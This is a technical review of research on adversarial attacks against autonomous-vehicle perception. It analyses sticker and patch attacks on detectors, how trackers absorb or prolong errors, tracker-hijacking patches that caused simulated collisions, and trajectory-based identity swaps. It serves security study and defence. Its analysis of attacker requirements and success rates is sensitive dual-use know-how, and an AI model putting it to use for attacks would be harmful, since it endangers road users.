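# Do Adversarial Attacks on Perception Carry Through to Tracking and Planning in Autonomous Vehicles?

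## The driving pipeline and what it means for an attack to carry through

Autonomous vehicles use learned models to find the signs, cars and people around them, and a deliberate change to the scene can make those models fail. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck two printed rectangles on a real stop sign, filmed it outdoors while approaching from 30 feet (about 9 m), and ran the video through YOLO v2, a leading object detector at the time. The detector missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames (63.5%).

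The experiment cannot show whether a car would have stopped because, as Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged, they attacked the detector in isolation. They also noted that a real vehicle would generally act on a majority of predictions rather than on a few frames. By that rule the attack would succeed, since the stickers hid the sign in most frames. But when the detections occur also matters. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) had already observed in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that YOLO detected a stickered sign only when the camera was close, "likely too late to react" and brake safely. If the same number of detections had come early in the approach, the car might have stopped safely.

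The stickers are an adversarial perturbation, a deliberate change to an input meant to make a learned model give a wrong output. In *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020) describe a model f that maps a true input x to an output f(x). The attacker looks for an input x′ close to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x), and ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the perturbation. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe such perturbations as imperceptible to the human eye. Attacks on real objects often relax that condition. The rectangles on the stop sign are visible, and Eykholt and colleagues required only that they pass for graffiti or a trick of the light. A perturbation confined to one area, such as a sticker or a poster, is called an adversarial patch, and an attacker can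 place one without access to the car's camera or computer.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers with full knowledge of YOLO v2's internals, which makes the attack white-box. They then tried the stickers on Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design. This black-box attack hid the sign in only 18.9% of frames outdoors. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a structured survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), adds a gray-box setting, in which the attacker lacks part of the information, such as the model's weights.

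### From the sensors to the brakes

Most of the research assumes a modular pipeline, in which each program works on the output of the one before.

Sensing supplies the raw data. Cameras produce images, LiDAR units time the return of laser pulses to build a cloud of three-dimensional points, and radar measures range and speed. Detection turns these data into a list of objects. YOLO v2, for example, divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position, a size, a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software discards low-scoring boxes and redundant overlapping ones, and passes on the rest. A stop sign is hidden if its score stays below the threshold in every box. The list then has no entry for the sign and no indication that one is missing. In a strictly modular design, the later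 stages receive only this list, so they cannot check the image for a missed sign.

Later stages of the pipeline can compare the list of detected objects with other information. Sensor fusion combines the output of several sensors into one estimate. Shafiee and colleagues distinguish early fusion, where a network mixes features from different sensors near its input, from late fusion, where each sensor has its own processing and the software merges the results at the end. With late fusion, a car missing from the camera's list may still be on the LiDAR's. A stored map can provide a similar check for fixed objects. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later survey that traces sensor errors through the whole vehicle, treats the absence of map data as a condition for a hidden traffic sign to affect planning.

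Multi-object tracking links detections of the same object across frames into a record called a track. In each frame, the tracker matches new detections to existing tracks and outputs each object's estimated position and velocity, along with its history. Trackers commonly open a track only after several consecutive detections and delete it only after several consecutive misses. The pipeline therefore keeps information from earlier frames, which a detector working frame by frame does not.

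Trajectory prediction uses the tracks to forecast where objects will go. It matters for cars and pedestrians but hardly at all for stop signs. Planning uses the forecasts, the traffic rules and the vehicle's own position to compute a trajectory, such as continuing, stopping or changing lanes. The vehicle's position comes from localization, a parallel branch that draws on satellite positioning, motion sensors and maps. Zhang and colleagues point out that a localization error can spread unusually widely because detection, prediction and planning all rely on localization. Finally, control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

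Not every driving system is divided into separate modules. An end-to-end driving model is a network trained jointly to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry predominantly used modular designs and used end-to-end ones only for demonstration. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes the cascade of perception, tracking, prediction and planning as the traditional design and presents end-to-end systems such as UniAD and VAD alongside it. An end-to-end system may have no separate tracker to catch a detector's mistake, and no explicit list of objects in which to find it.

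### Measuring the detector and measuring the car

The 63.5% in the stop-sign experiment is a component-level success rate, meaning the share of frames or inputs on which the attacked model, tested on its own, gives the wrong output. A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle does, such as a collision, a run stop sign or needless braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured the system-level effect as the share of approaches to a junction in which the car crossed the stop line. Converting a component-level rate into a system-level one requires knowing where along the road the missed frames fell and how many came in a row. In the paper's first tests, no attack made the simulated car run the sign, although the most effective attack had a component-level rate above 70%.

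Even as a measure of the detector alone, the component-level rate needs to be compared with how often the detector misses a clean sign. The rate was 71.2% for a reproduction of Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLO v2, averaged over nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 m. In the five ranges beyond 20 m, YOLO v2 did not detect the clean sign either, so the average includes misses that would have happened without the attack.

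Shen and colleagues describe the problem as two gaps that an attacker must cross. The first is between a change that works on pixels and one that works in the physical world, where distance, angle and light vary. The second is between one model's wrong output and wrong driving. Stickers on a real sign cross the first gap. This report is about the second, which an attack can fail to cross for ordinary reasons, for example because the missed object was too far away to matter for emergency braking.

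Tests of the second gap come in two forms. In an open-loop test, the vehicle's actions don't affect what its sensors receive next. The stop-sign video is an example because every frame was recorded before the detector processed the first. Even if a tracker and a planner were added and the planner ordered hard braking, the next frame would be the same. In a closed-loop test, on a real vehicle or in a simulator, braking changes the next image. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, gives this feedback from outputs to later inputs as the reason errors can cascade.

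The feedback can also help the car, because slowing down after one doubtful detection gives it more chances to confirm that detection. It follows from the geometry in Wang and colleagues' paper that a camera taking η frames per second records ηd/v frames while the car covers a distance d at speed v. At 20 frames per second, the camera records about six frames over five metres of road at 35 mph and about nine at 25 mph. A recording cannot show this effect.

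The result of a closed-loop test still depends on what the experimenter includes in it. Wang and colleagues list three things that a test must specify, which they collectively call the system model.

- The rest of the driving software, meaning everything that runs after the attacked component. For stop signs they used a tracker based on a Kalman filter (an estimator that predicts an object's position and velocity, then corrects them with each new detection), a lane-following planner from Baidu's open-source Apollo system, and standard controllers for speed and steering.
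- The physical properties of the vehicle, including its limits of acceleration and braking, its steering rates and the mounting positions of its sensors.
- The driving scenario with the attacker's goal. This covers the speed limit, the lane width, the place of the sign beside the road and the traffic rules, as well as the event that counts as success: crossing the stop line in one case, hitting a pedestrian in another.

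The second item, the minimum braking distance, changes how to interpret the opening experiment. It is the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop from its current speed, which is v²/2a for constant deceleration a. At 30 mph, it is 15 m at 6 m/s² and 26 m at 3.4 m/s², the two braking rates that Wang and colleagues tested. Once the car is closer than that, detecting the sign no longer helps it stop in time. An attack also makes no difference beyond the distance at which the detector begins to find an unaltered sign, because the detector would miss the sign anyway. Only errors between these two distances, or errors that start there and persist, can make the car run the sign.

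Eykholt and colleagues began filming at about 9 m. A car travelling at 30 mph would have had to brake at least 6 m before that point, so the 63.5% covers a stretch of road where it was already too late to start braking. At 20 mph the braking distance is just under 7 m, so detector errors in the first metres of the video could still affect whether the car stops in time. Whether the same detector result matters for the driving therefore depends on the car's speed.

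### Absorbed, passed on or enlarged

Each stage after the attacked one can absorb an error, pass it on or enlarge it. It absorbs the error when its output is close enough to what it would have been without the attack that the driving doesn't change. For example, a tracker can maintain a car's track through two missed frames. A stage passes the error on when its output is wrong in the same way and for about as long. If the detector permanently loses a stop sign, for instance, the tracker deletes the track and the planner plans no stop. A stage enlarges the error when the error in its output lasts longer, is further from the truth or is closer to the vehicle's path than the error in its input.

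Zhang and colleagues give an example of enlargement. An attacker uses laser pulses to make a LiDAR report a vehicle that does not exist. Placing this phantom directly in front of the car is difficult, so a mid-range phantom is more practical. On its own, a mid-range phantom gives the planner little reason to brake hard. But if it appears to move, the tracker gives it a velocity, and the predictor may extend its path to a point just ahead of the car. The planner then brakes, even though the LiDAR never reported a vehicle at that point.

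Under the general rules that Zhang and colleagues use to draw such chains, tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one, prediction can turn a distant error into a nearby one, and fusion can suppress an error that comes from one sensor. These rules are expert judgement, and two specialists drew up each chain by hand from published papers and then reconciled their versions. The chains are therefore a good guide to where an error could grow, but they are not evidence of how often that happens.

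The three labels describe how a particular stage affects a particular error, so all three can apply to the same tracker. Its memory bridges short gaps in false tracks as well as correct ones. An error that grows at one stage may not affect the vehicle. If a wrong track belongs to a car that will never cross the vehicle's path, the planner may compute the same trajectory as before.

Much of the literature has started by presuming either that attacks carry through or that they don't. Shafiee and colleagues argue that because perception comes first, its incorrect conclusions "will propagate to later components" and may lead to fatal decisions. The order of the pipeline partly supports this, since a planner cannot stop for a sign that is missing from its input. But their argument treats the later stages as if each used only the latest frame from one sensor.

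Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, made an early version of the optimistic argument that redundancy later in the pipeline removes perception errors. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. With one of their three attack methods, YOLO found the altered signs 45% as often as clean ones at 0.5 m, and 96% as often at 1.5 m. They inferred that a perturbation works only over a narrow range of distances, so a car approaching the sign will classify most frames correctly and its controller will make the right decision most of the time. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 m the detector found only 28% of the clean signs, so the rates were similar there because it did badly on both kinds of sign, and Lu and colleagues didn't test a controller.

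Shen and colleagues count the paper's conclusion among early beliefs that later work overturned, citing the 2018 physical attacks on detectors. Those attacks did refute the premise that detectors get most frames right. But they were also tested only on detectors, so they did not test the paper's other premise, that a vehicle can tolerate a good number of wrong frames.

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied whether attacks on detection carry through to tracking. Attacks that targeted the detector without accounting for the tracker needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, which no existing technique could achieve. An attack designed around the tracker succeeded almost every time, altering three frames on average.

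## How object tracking absorbs missed and false detections

The 98% figure from Jia and colleagues depends on how long a tracker keeps an object that the detector no longer finds. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a minimal tracker called SORT, on which several later trackers build. SORT uses only the position and size of the detector's boxes, not what the objects look like.

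### Prediction, matching and correction

SORT stores seven numbers for each object: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, its area, its aspect ratio, and the rates at which the first three change. When a new frame arrives, a Kalman filter first predicts where each box should now be, assuming constant velocity. For one coordinate, with position x, velocity v and time Δt between frames, the prediction is:

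x⁻ = x + vΔt

v⁻ = v

The minus sign marks values that the filter computes before it uses the new frame's detections. The filter also keeps a variance P, which measures how uncertain the predicted position is. P grows with every prediction, since a small error in velocity adds up to a larger error in position.

The tracker then compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes have an IoU of 0.67 if one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, and 0.33 if it is shifted 50 pixels. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total IoU. Suppose track A overlaps detection 1 by 0.6 and detection 2 by 0.5, while track B overlaps only detection 1, by 0.55. Pairing A with detection 1 would leave B without a match, so the algorithm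 pairs A with detection 2 and B with detection 1. SORT also rejects any pair below a minimum IoU, which stops a distant box from continuing a track just because no other box is available.

Finally, the filter corrects each matched track. If z is the position of the matched detection, then:

x = x⁻ + K₁(z − x⁻), where K₁ = P / (P + σ²)

v = v⁻ + K₂(z − x⁻), where K₂ = C / (P + σ²)

C is the covariance between the errors in position and velocity. The filter uses it to infer velocity, which the detector doesn't measure. If an object keeps appearing ahead of its predicted position, it must be moving faster than the filter estimated.

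The measurement-noise setting, σ², is the engineer's estimate of how far detected boxes scatter around the true position. Jia and colleagues report that it usually ranges from 0.01 to 10 in practice. With P = 1, K₁ is 0.99 when σ² is 0.01 and 0.09 when σ² is 10, so a box displaced by 10 pixels shifts the estimate by 9.9 pixels at the low setting and 0.9 pixels at the high one. The difference is smaller in a running filter, where P also rises with σ². A high setting reduces the effect of a misplaced box, but it also makes the tracker slower to respond when a car ahead brakes.

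When no detection matches a track, the filter has no measurement (z) to correct its prediction with, so it uses the predicted position as the object's position for that frame. The measurement noise setting is used only in the correction, so it has little effect on attacks that erase an object. It does matter for tracker hijacking, which shifts the box instead.

### Creating and deleting tracks

The tracker uses a Kalman filter to estimate where an object is and two separate thresholds to determine whether it exists. It creates a track after H consecutive detections (the hit count) and deletes the track after R consecutive misses (the reserved age).

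A tracker with H = 4 and R = 6 adds a car to its output after four consecutive detections and deletes the car's track after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses a tracked car in five consecutive frames, the tracker outputs a predicted position each time, so the planner still receives a position for the car. A detection in the sixth frame corrects the track and resets the count of misses to zero. If the detector misses the car in the sixth frame too, the car disappears from the output until it is detected in four consecutive frames. The same rules keep a phantom car from reaching the planner if it appears in only three consecutive frames. If it appears in four, it reaches the planner and stays in the output until the detector has failed to report it for six consecutive frames.

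A single detection resets the count of missed frames, so the spacing of the errors matters more than their number. An attack that hides the car in five out of every six frames has a component-level success rate of 83% but never deletes the track, as long as each remaining detection matches it. Hiding the car for six frames in a row deletes the track, even if those are the only hidden frames in a minute of video.

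The rules help the attacker when no track exists yet, as when a car first approaches a stop sign. The tracker treats runs of fewer than H detections as noise, even when they are correct, so the attack need only prevent H consecutive detections. With H = 4, hiding the sign in every fourth frame would be enough, which is a success rate of 25%. If the detector instead misses the sign at random in 70% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, four consecutive detections take 175 frames on average, or nearly nine seconds at 20 frames per second.

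A track can also fail before R frames have passed, because its predictions drift. Suppose the velocity estimate for a box 100 pixels wide is wrong by 5 pixels per frame, and the minimum IoU is 0.3. If the detector finds the object again after nine missed frames, the predicted box is 50 pixels off and still matches. After ten missed frames, it is 55 pixels off, the IoU is 0.29, and the match fails. The old track then continues without a real object behind it, and the tracker must start a new one for the object. In recorded driving video, Jia and colleagues found that attacks that only erased an object, for fewer than R frames, still broke its track in up to about 25% of cases. This happened because the vehicle's heading sometimes changed during the gap, so the object no longer lined up with the prediction when it was detected again.

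### The chance of a long enough gap

Published values of R differ by up to a factor of twelve. Wang and colleagues list (H, R) as (4, 6) for Baidu Apollo and (3, 5) for Autoware.AI, both open-source driving systems, and (4, 40) for a research tracker. Jia and colleagues used (6, 60) to derive their 98% figure.

If an attack fools each frame independently with probability p, it fools a given run of R frames throughout with probability p^R.

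| Tracker setting | R | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Baidu Apollo | 6 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Research tracker | 40 | under 0.000001 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Jia and colleagues | 60 | under 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.30 |

If an attack hides an object from the detector in nine out of ten frames, and misses are independent between frames, it has a better than even chance of hiding the object for all of any given six frames, but almost no chance of doing so for any given 60. The attack is therefore much less likely to delete a track if the tracker waits for 60 consecutive misses instead of six.

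These probabilities are for a single run, but a run could begin at many different frames during a drive. Under the same assumption of independence, the average number of frames until the first run of R misses is complete is (p^−R − 1)/(1 − p). For p = 0.9 and 20 frames per second, this is about 9 frames (less than half a second) at R = 6 and about 667 frames (33 seconds) at R = 40. A car at 30 mph travels more than 400 m in 33 seconds, many times the distance at which the cameras in these studies could detect a stop sign. Even with p = 0.98, a run of 60 takes 118 frames on average, or about four seconds at 30 frames per second.

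### Why errors are not independent

Distance, viewing angle and light change little from one frame to the next, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In road recordings by Wang and colleagues, the success of one attack on the detector YOLO v5 varied strongly with distance. The attack succeeded in an average of 41% of frames across nine distance ranges. It succeeded in every frame beyond 35 m, 96% of frames between 30 and 35 m, 52% between 25 and 30 m, 12% between 20 and 25 m, and almost none between 5 and 20 m. The sign stood at the roadside, so the viewing angle changed along with the distance.

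If p is the 41% average, the chance that a given run of six frames contains only misses is about 0.5%. If p is the rate measured between 30 and 35 m, the chance is 79%, although the detector also missed the unaltered sign in nearly half the frames at that distance. The average is misleading because p^R rises steeply as p approaches 1. For example, an attack that always works on the first half of an approach and works 80% of the time on the second half has an average rate of 90%. If misses were independent at that rate, a given run of 40 frames would have a 1.5% chance of containing only misses, but if the first half lasts 40 frames, a gap of that length is certain.

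Clustering therefore makes the tracker more likely to lose the sign somewhere. But correct detections also cluster, and in these recordings they clustered close to the sign. Between 20 and 25 m, YOLO v5 found the attacked sign in 88% of frames. At 35 mph, the camera captures about six frames over those five metres. If the errors in those frames were independent, the chance of four consecutive detections would be about 75%. The minimum braking distance at that speed is about 20 m, with braking at 6 m/s². So if the tracker deleted the sign's track at 30 m, it would probably create a new one before the car had to brake.

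That is consistent with how Wang and colleagues explain their first simulations, in which no attack made the car run the sign. They say the tracker always had a track of the sign before the car reached the minimum braking distance. However, their simulation may understate long gaps, because it removed detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance range. This method keeps the differences between ranges but loses any clustering within a range, such as that caused by several seconds of glare or by a patch that fails only at one angle.

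### Where the 98% comes from

Jia and colleagues calculated their threshold from R = 60 at 30 frames per second. An attack that fools the detector in 59 of 60 consecutive frames (98.3%) leaves one detection, which can reset the count of missed frames, so the attack must succeed in all 60 to be sure of deleting the track. The same calculation gives 97.5% for R = 40, 83% for R = 6 and 80% for R = 5.

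The percentage applies only to one window of R frames, not to the whole drive, and within that window the attack must succeed in every frame. The average success rate over a longer recording can be far lower. For example, sixty consecutive misses in five minutes of video would satisfy the rule with an overall success rate below 1%.

The value R = 60 comes from *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which sets the threshold for starting a track at 0.2 times the frame rate and the threshold for ending one at twice the frame rate. This gives (6, 60) at 30 frames per second and (4, 40) at 20, so the last two rows of the table come from the same rule and aren't independent evidence that trackers use long memories. Zhu and colleagues chose the values that gave the best accuracy on the training videos of MOT16, a public benchmark made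 up mainly of pedestrian scenes, and didn't test them in a driving system.

Their tracker also applies the two-second limit to something different, the time an object remains lost. It follows each object by its appearance and treats the object as lost when tracking by appearance becomes unreliable or when the tracked box has overlapped too few recent detections. Before resuming the track, the software compares image features to check that it has found the same object. Jia and colleagues applied the limit to a tracker that matches boxes by IoU alone. Without an appearance check, two seconds of uncorrected prediction is a long time, because the predicted box may by then lie over another car.

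Jia and colleagues acknowledged that real deployments usually use smaller values of R and H, and they repeated their comparison with R = 5 and H = 2. An attack on detection alone then had to fool the detector in five consecutive frames to be sure of success. This greatly weakens the claim that no existing attack could meet the requirement. The strongest road test they cite reached a 72% success rate from a car travelling at 30 km/h. If the outcome in each frame were independent, that attack would take about 22 frames on average to cause six consecutive misses, or roughly one second at 20 frames per second. With R = 60, it would in practice never delete a track.

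So a tracker can absorb a high rate of detection errors, but the 98% figure applies to one setting. The choice of setting also affected how often the attacked car ran the stop sign in later simulations by Wang and colleagues.

### The trade-off for the designer

A designer could resist erasure attacks by making R very large, but the tracker would then keep tracking objects that are no longer there. With R = 60 at 30 frames per second, a false track survives for two seconds after its last detection, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 m. With R = 6 at 20 frames per second, it survives for 0.3 seconds, and the car travels 4 m. False tracks can also arise without an attack, such as when a pedestrian steps behind a van or a car turns off the road.

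Bewley and colleagues went to the opposite extreme and deleted a track after a single missed frame. They argued that a constant-velocity model predicts real motion poorly, so position errors build up over long gaps, and that deleting lost tracks early keeps the software fast. An object that reappears gets a new identity. This is acceptable on a benchmark, but with R = 1 the tracker gives almost no protection against erased detections, because every missed frame ends the track and the object must pass its trial period again.

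Setting H involves a similar trade-off. Raising it delays the recognition of every real object and helps only a little against a persistent attack. If each frame independently has a 90% chance of a false detection, a given run of four frames creates a phantom track with probability 0.66 when H is 4, and a given run of six does so with probability 0.53 when H is 6. At 30 frames per second, six frames take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 3 m.

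Current open-source software has partly moved away from fixed frame counts. The documentation for the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, part of the successor to Autoware.AI, gives a default track lifetime of 1.0 second. If detections arrive ten times per second, R = 10, and an attack with p = 0.9 would fool all ten frames in a given run with probability 0.35. The default falls between the short memory listed for Apollo and the two seconds in Zhu and colleagues' work. The tracker uses an extended Kalman filter, which handles non-linear motion, with separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and large vehicles. It also limits matches by distance, area and overlap.

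Autoware also gives each track a probability of existence that falls gradually when detections stop. A code review by CodeScene (2026) reproduces a change from August 2025 that lengthened the half-life of this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds "to mitigate tracker lost". After one second without a detection, the probability now falls to 25% of its earlier value instead of 10%. The developers were evidently losing tracks in ordinary use and accepted that false tracks would also last longer.

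Another way to ease the trade-off is to require stronger evidence for creating a track than for continuing one. Autoware accepts up to twelve streams of detections, from sources such as LiDAR, radar and camera–LiDAR fusion, and engineers can set whether each stream may start new tracks. WATonomous' *Multi-Object Tracking*, a package for another open-source vehicle, adapts ByteTrack, which uses low-confidence detections to continue existing tracks but not to start new ones. Against such a tracker, an attack that pushes a car's confidence score just below the usual detection threshold may not cause a miss. The attacker has to lower the score further and keep it there for the whole gap in detections.

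### When the errors persist

None of these rules helps much once false detections last longer than the trial period. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked the detectors YOLO v3 and YOLO v4 in the CARLA driving simulator and passed the results to four trackers: SORT, two successors that also compare appearance (Deep SORT and Strong SORT), and OC-SORT, which improves the motion estimate without another neural network. They slightly altered the camera image in each of 300 consecutive frames, on seven maps, to fill the scene with small false boxes.

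Tracking hardly suffered in the first frames, when false boxes were rare, but the trackers failed as the attack built up. Wu and colleagues measured the damage with HOTA, which combines detection accuracy with the consistency of identities over time. With YOLO v3 it fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, and with YOLO v4 to 25–27%. Under attack, HOTA differed by only about two percentage points between trackers, much less than between detectors. A second score, MOTA, is 100% minus the total of missed objects, false objects and identity switches as a percentage of all true objects. Its worst value was −773%, or almost nine errors for every true object.

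The result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues, because 300 frames is more than every value of H and R in the table. But it assumes an attacker who can edit the whole digital image in every frame, which gives much more control than placing a sticker on a car. The scores also count every false box equally, regardless of its position or label. When Wu and colleagues used one fixed perturbation for all frames, YOLO v3 labelled most of the false boxes as birds, and YOLO v4 labelled most of them as chairs. The researchers note that driving software, which mainly tracks vehicles, often filters out such boxes.

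## Attacks that use the tracker to prolong a detection error

Wu and colleagues corrupted 300 frames in a row to overwhelm the trackers they tested. Tracker hijacking, which Jia and colleagues designed to exploit the tracker, needs only two or three. The false detections change the tracker's estimate of an object's velocity, so the track keeps moving in the wrong direction after the false detections stop.

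### How a track separates from its object

The attack must make the detector miss the object's true box and, in the same frame, report a false box of similar size, shifted slightly in a direction that the attacker has chosen. If the shift is small enough, the tracker matches the false box to the object's existing track. The Kalman filter then moves the track towards the false box and estimates that the object is moving in that direction. By the time the detector finds the object in its true position again, the track may be too far away to match it.

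Suppose a car's box is 80 pixels wide and stays at position 100 in the image. The filter corrects its predicted position by half of the difference between the detection and the prediction, and its velocity by 0.3 of that difference. The tracker accepts a match at an IoU of 0.3 or more. In each attacked frame, the detector reports the car 20 pixels to the right of the predicted position.

| Attacked frame | Prediction | False box | Corrected position | Velocity (pixels per frame) | Next prediction | IoU of next prediction with true box |
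|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 110 | 6 | 116 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 116 | 136 | 126 | 12 | 138 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 138 | 158 | 148 | 18 | 166 | 0.10 |

If the attack stops after two frames, the prediction is 138. The true box at 100 still matches, and later corrections bring the track back. After three frames the prediction is 166 and the match fails. The track then moves another 18 pixels to the right each frame, even though the detector has stopped making errors.

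With n attacked frames and a shift of s pixels, the prediction is s(0.5n + 0.15n(n + 1)) pixels from the car. This distance grows faster than n because every false box adds to the velocity, and the velocity adds to the position in each later frame.

The attacker can succeed with a false box in only one frame. In this example, the largest shift that still matches is 43 pixels, and one false box at that distance gives the track a velocity of about 13 pixels per frame. If the detector then misses the car for one frame, the filter extrapolates, and the next prediction is 47 pixels from the true box, which is too far to match. Jia and colleagues also note that their patch has to create a false box only in the first frame and can then hide the car. The tracker bridges the gap by extrapolating, which protects it against plain erasure but here moves the track away from the car.

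Once the match has failed, the tracker has a track that no longer corresponds to a car and no track for the real car. It keeps the false track for R frames and outputs a track for the real car again only after H consecutive detections. Jia and colleagues describe two scenarios in which these delays could be dangerous.

- In a move-in attack, the patch is on a car parked at the roadside, and the track moves towards the middle of the road. To the planner this looks like a vehicle cutting in, and the vehicle may brake hard.
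- In a move-out attack, the patch is on the back of the car ahead, and the track moves out of the lane. The real car is then missing from the tracker's output for H frames.

The higher R that makes erasure harder also makes a move-in phantom last longer. The phantom lasts two seconds with H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames per second, compared with 0.3 seconds with Apollo's settings at 20 frames per second. The move-out gap lasts about 0.2 seconds in both cases, but it begins only when the detector recovers. While the patch is still working, the tracker also gives the wrong position for the car ahead.

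### What the original experiment measured

Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of road videos, and picked 20 by hand. Ten showed a parked car suitable for a move-in attack, and the other ten showed a car driving ahead, suitable for a move-out attack. They edited a small area on the back of each car and ran the video through the detector YOLOv3 and a tracker that combined a Kalman filter with IoU matching.

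Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average, whatever the values of R and H. With three attacked frames, it succeeded almost every time, while plain erasure succeeded at most about 25% of the time. Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames. Jia and colleagues explain that a parked car already drifts outwards in the image as the autonomous vehicle approaches, so a track pushed towards the road separates from the parked car sooner.

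A single attacked frame was enough in 50% of cases when the filter's measurement-noise setting was 0.1, and in 30% when it was 0.01. This is surprising because a lower setting gives each false box more weight. But if both percentages refer to all 20 clips, the difference is only four clips, which is too few to show how the setting affects the attack.

The results come from recorded video with digitally edited frames, so no camera had to capture a printed patch and no vehicle could react. Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car's true box no longer matched any track when the attack stopped. They didn't count how many phantoms entered the vehicle's lane or how many would have caused braking. Because the clips were hand-picked, the results also don't show how often suitable situations arise on the road.

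### From edited video to a printed patch

A hijacking patch has more to do than a patch that only hides a car, because it must hide one box and create another in a particular place. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original hijacking method against Apollo's tracker and found an average success rate of 24.8% with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth, YOLOX. The patches tended to erase the car's box without replacing it, leave it almost unchanged, or surround it with several boxes.

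These rates don't directly contradict the nearly 100% that Jia and colleagues reported, because the two groups measured different things. Jia and colleagues plotted success against the number of consecutive frames in which the patch reliably fools the detector, so their result describes how the tracker responds once the required false boxes exist. The lower rates also depend on how hard it is to make the detector produce those boxes, so they are closer to what an attacker would achieve with the original method.

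*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) had already demonstrated hijacking in the physical world on a different type of tracker, the Siamese tracker, which follows a single object by comparing later images with a reference image of it. These trackers produce a heatmap of the object's likely positions, and the attack, AttrackZone, moved the heatmap's peak by projecting a pattern into the scene. It achieved its goals 92% of the time in digital and physical tests, in 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. However, the projector needs dark surroundings, and a driving system has to track many objects at once, so the 92% success rate is little evidence of how well the attack would work on the trackers used in vehicles.

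Ma, Wang and colleagues presented an early hijacking attack on the trackers of real driving systems in 2023, as a work in progress. In *ControlLoc*, the group then developed a printable patch. The attacker must know the detector's internals but not the tracker's. The main change is that the optimization first makes the false box appear and the true one disappear, and then refines the false box's shape and position. Jia and colleagues had pursued these aims together, and according to Ma and colleagues, the aims interfered with one another.

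In digital tests on 40 clips from two driving datasets, the new patches hijacked the track in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. The tests covered every combination of four detectors and four trackers. The success rate was lowest against Apollo's tracker, at 96.9%. It was 97.5% against StrongSORT, even though StrongSORT compares appearance, which might be expected to reunite a recovered car with its old track.

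For the physical test, Ma and colleagues attached a 29-inch (74 cm) square patch to the back of a sedan and filmed the car inside a parking structure and on the structure's roof. They ran the footage through Apollo's detector and tracker. The attack succeeded in 31 of 40 videos (77.5%), and the unmodified car never produced the effect. The attack worked better on the sunlit roof (85%) than in the dimmer interior (70%).

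With Apollo driving at 20 and 40 km/h in the LGSVL simulator, move-in attacks caused unnecessary emergency stops in 91.3% of runs and move-out attacks caused collisions in 71.3%, for an average of 81.3% over 160 runs. Neither outcome occurred without an attack.

However, Ma and colleagues inserted the positions of hijacked tracks from the parking-structure tests into Apollo rather than showing the patch to the simulated camera. The rates therefore appear to measure how often a successful hijack led to a stop or collision, excluding videos in which the patch failed. The lighting results support this reading, because the patch worked less often in the dim interior than on the bright roof, yet tracks from the interior caused more stops and collisions (85% versus 77.5%). If this reading is correct, the chance that a printed patch causes the intended outcome is its hijacking success rate multiplied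 by the stop or collision rate, which gives about 73% for an unnecessary stop and 53% for a collision.

Inserting the error also breaks part of the closed loop. Apollo could brake and so change its distance from the other car, but the new distance and viewing angle could not stop the patch from working, as they might on a road. The result is still much stronger evidence than a lost match in recorded video, because a complete driving system responded to the false track.

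### Attacks that swap identities

A tracker can also make mistakes when every detection is correct. If it matches two objects to each other's tracks, the planner still receives both positions, but the forecast for each object may be based on the other's past movement.

Earlier attacks of this kind edited the video. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One adds digital noise where the paths of two pedestrians cross. The other erases a person's box and surrounds it with similar false ones, so that the box joins a false track when it reappears. This second attack was ineffective against advanced trackers that compare appearance.

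Wang, Man and colleagues instead changed only how a person moves. Their attack, AdvTraj, exploits the tracker's rule of minimising the total mismatch over all pairs. Suppose the tracker predicts the attacker at position 50 and a nearby pedestrian at 60. The attacker suddenly speeds up and appears at 62, while the pedestrian appears at 58. If mismatch is simplified to distance in pixels, the correct pairing has a total of 12 + 2 = 14 and the exchanged pairing has 8 + 2 = 10, so the tracker swaps the two people's identities. The attack works because the filter assumes constant velocity and so predicts sudden acceleration and braking badly.

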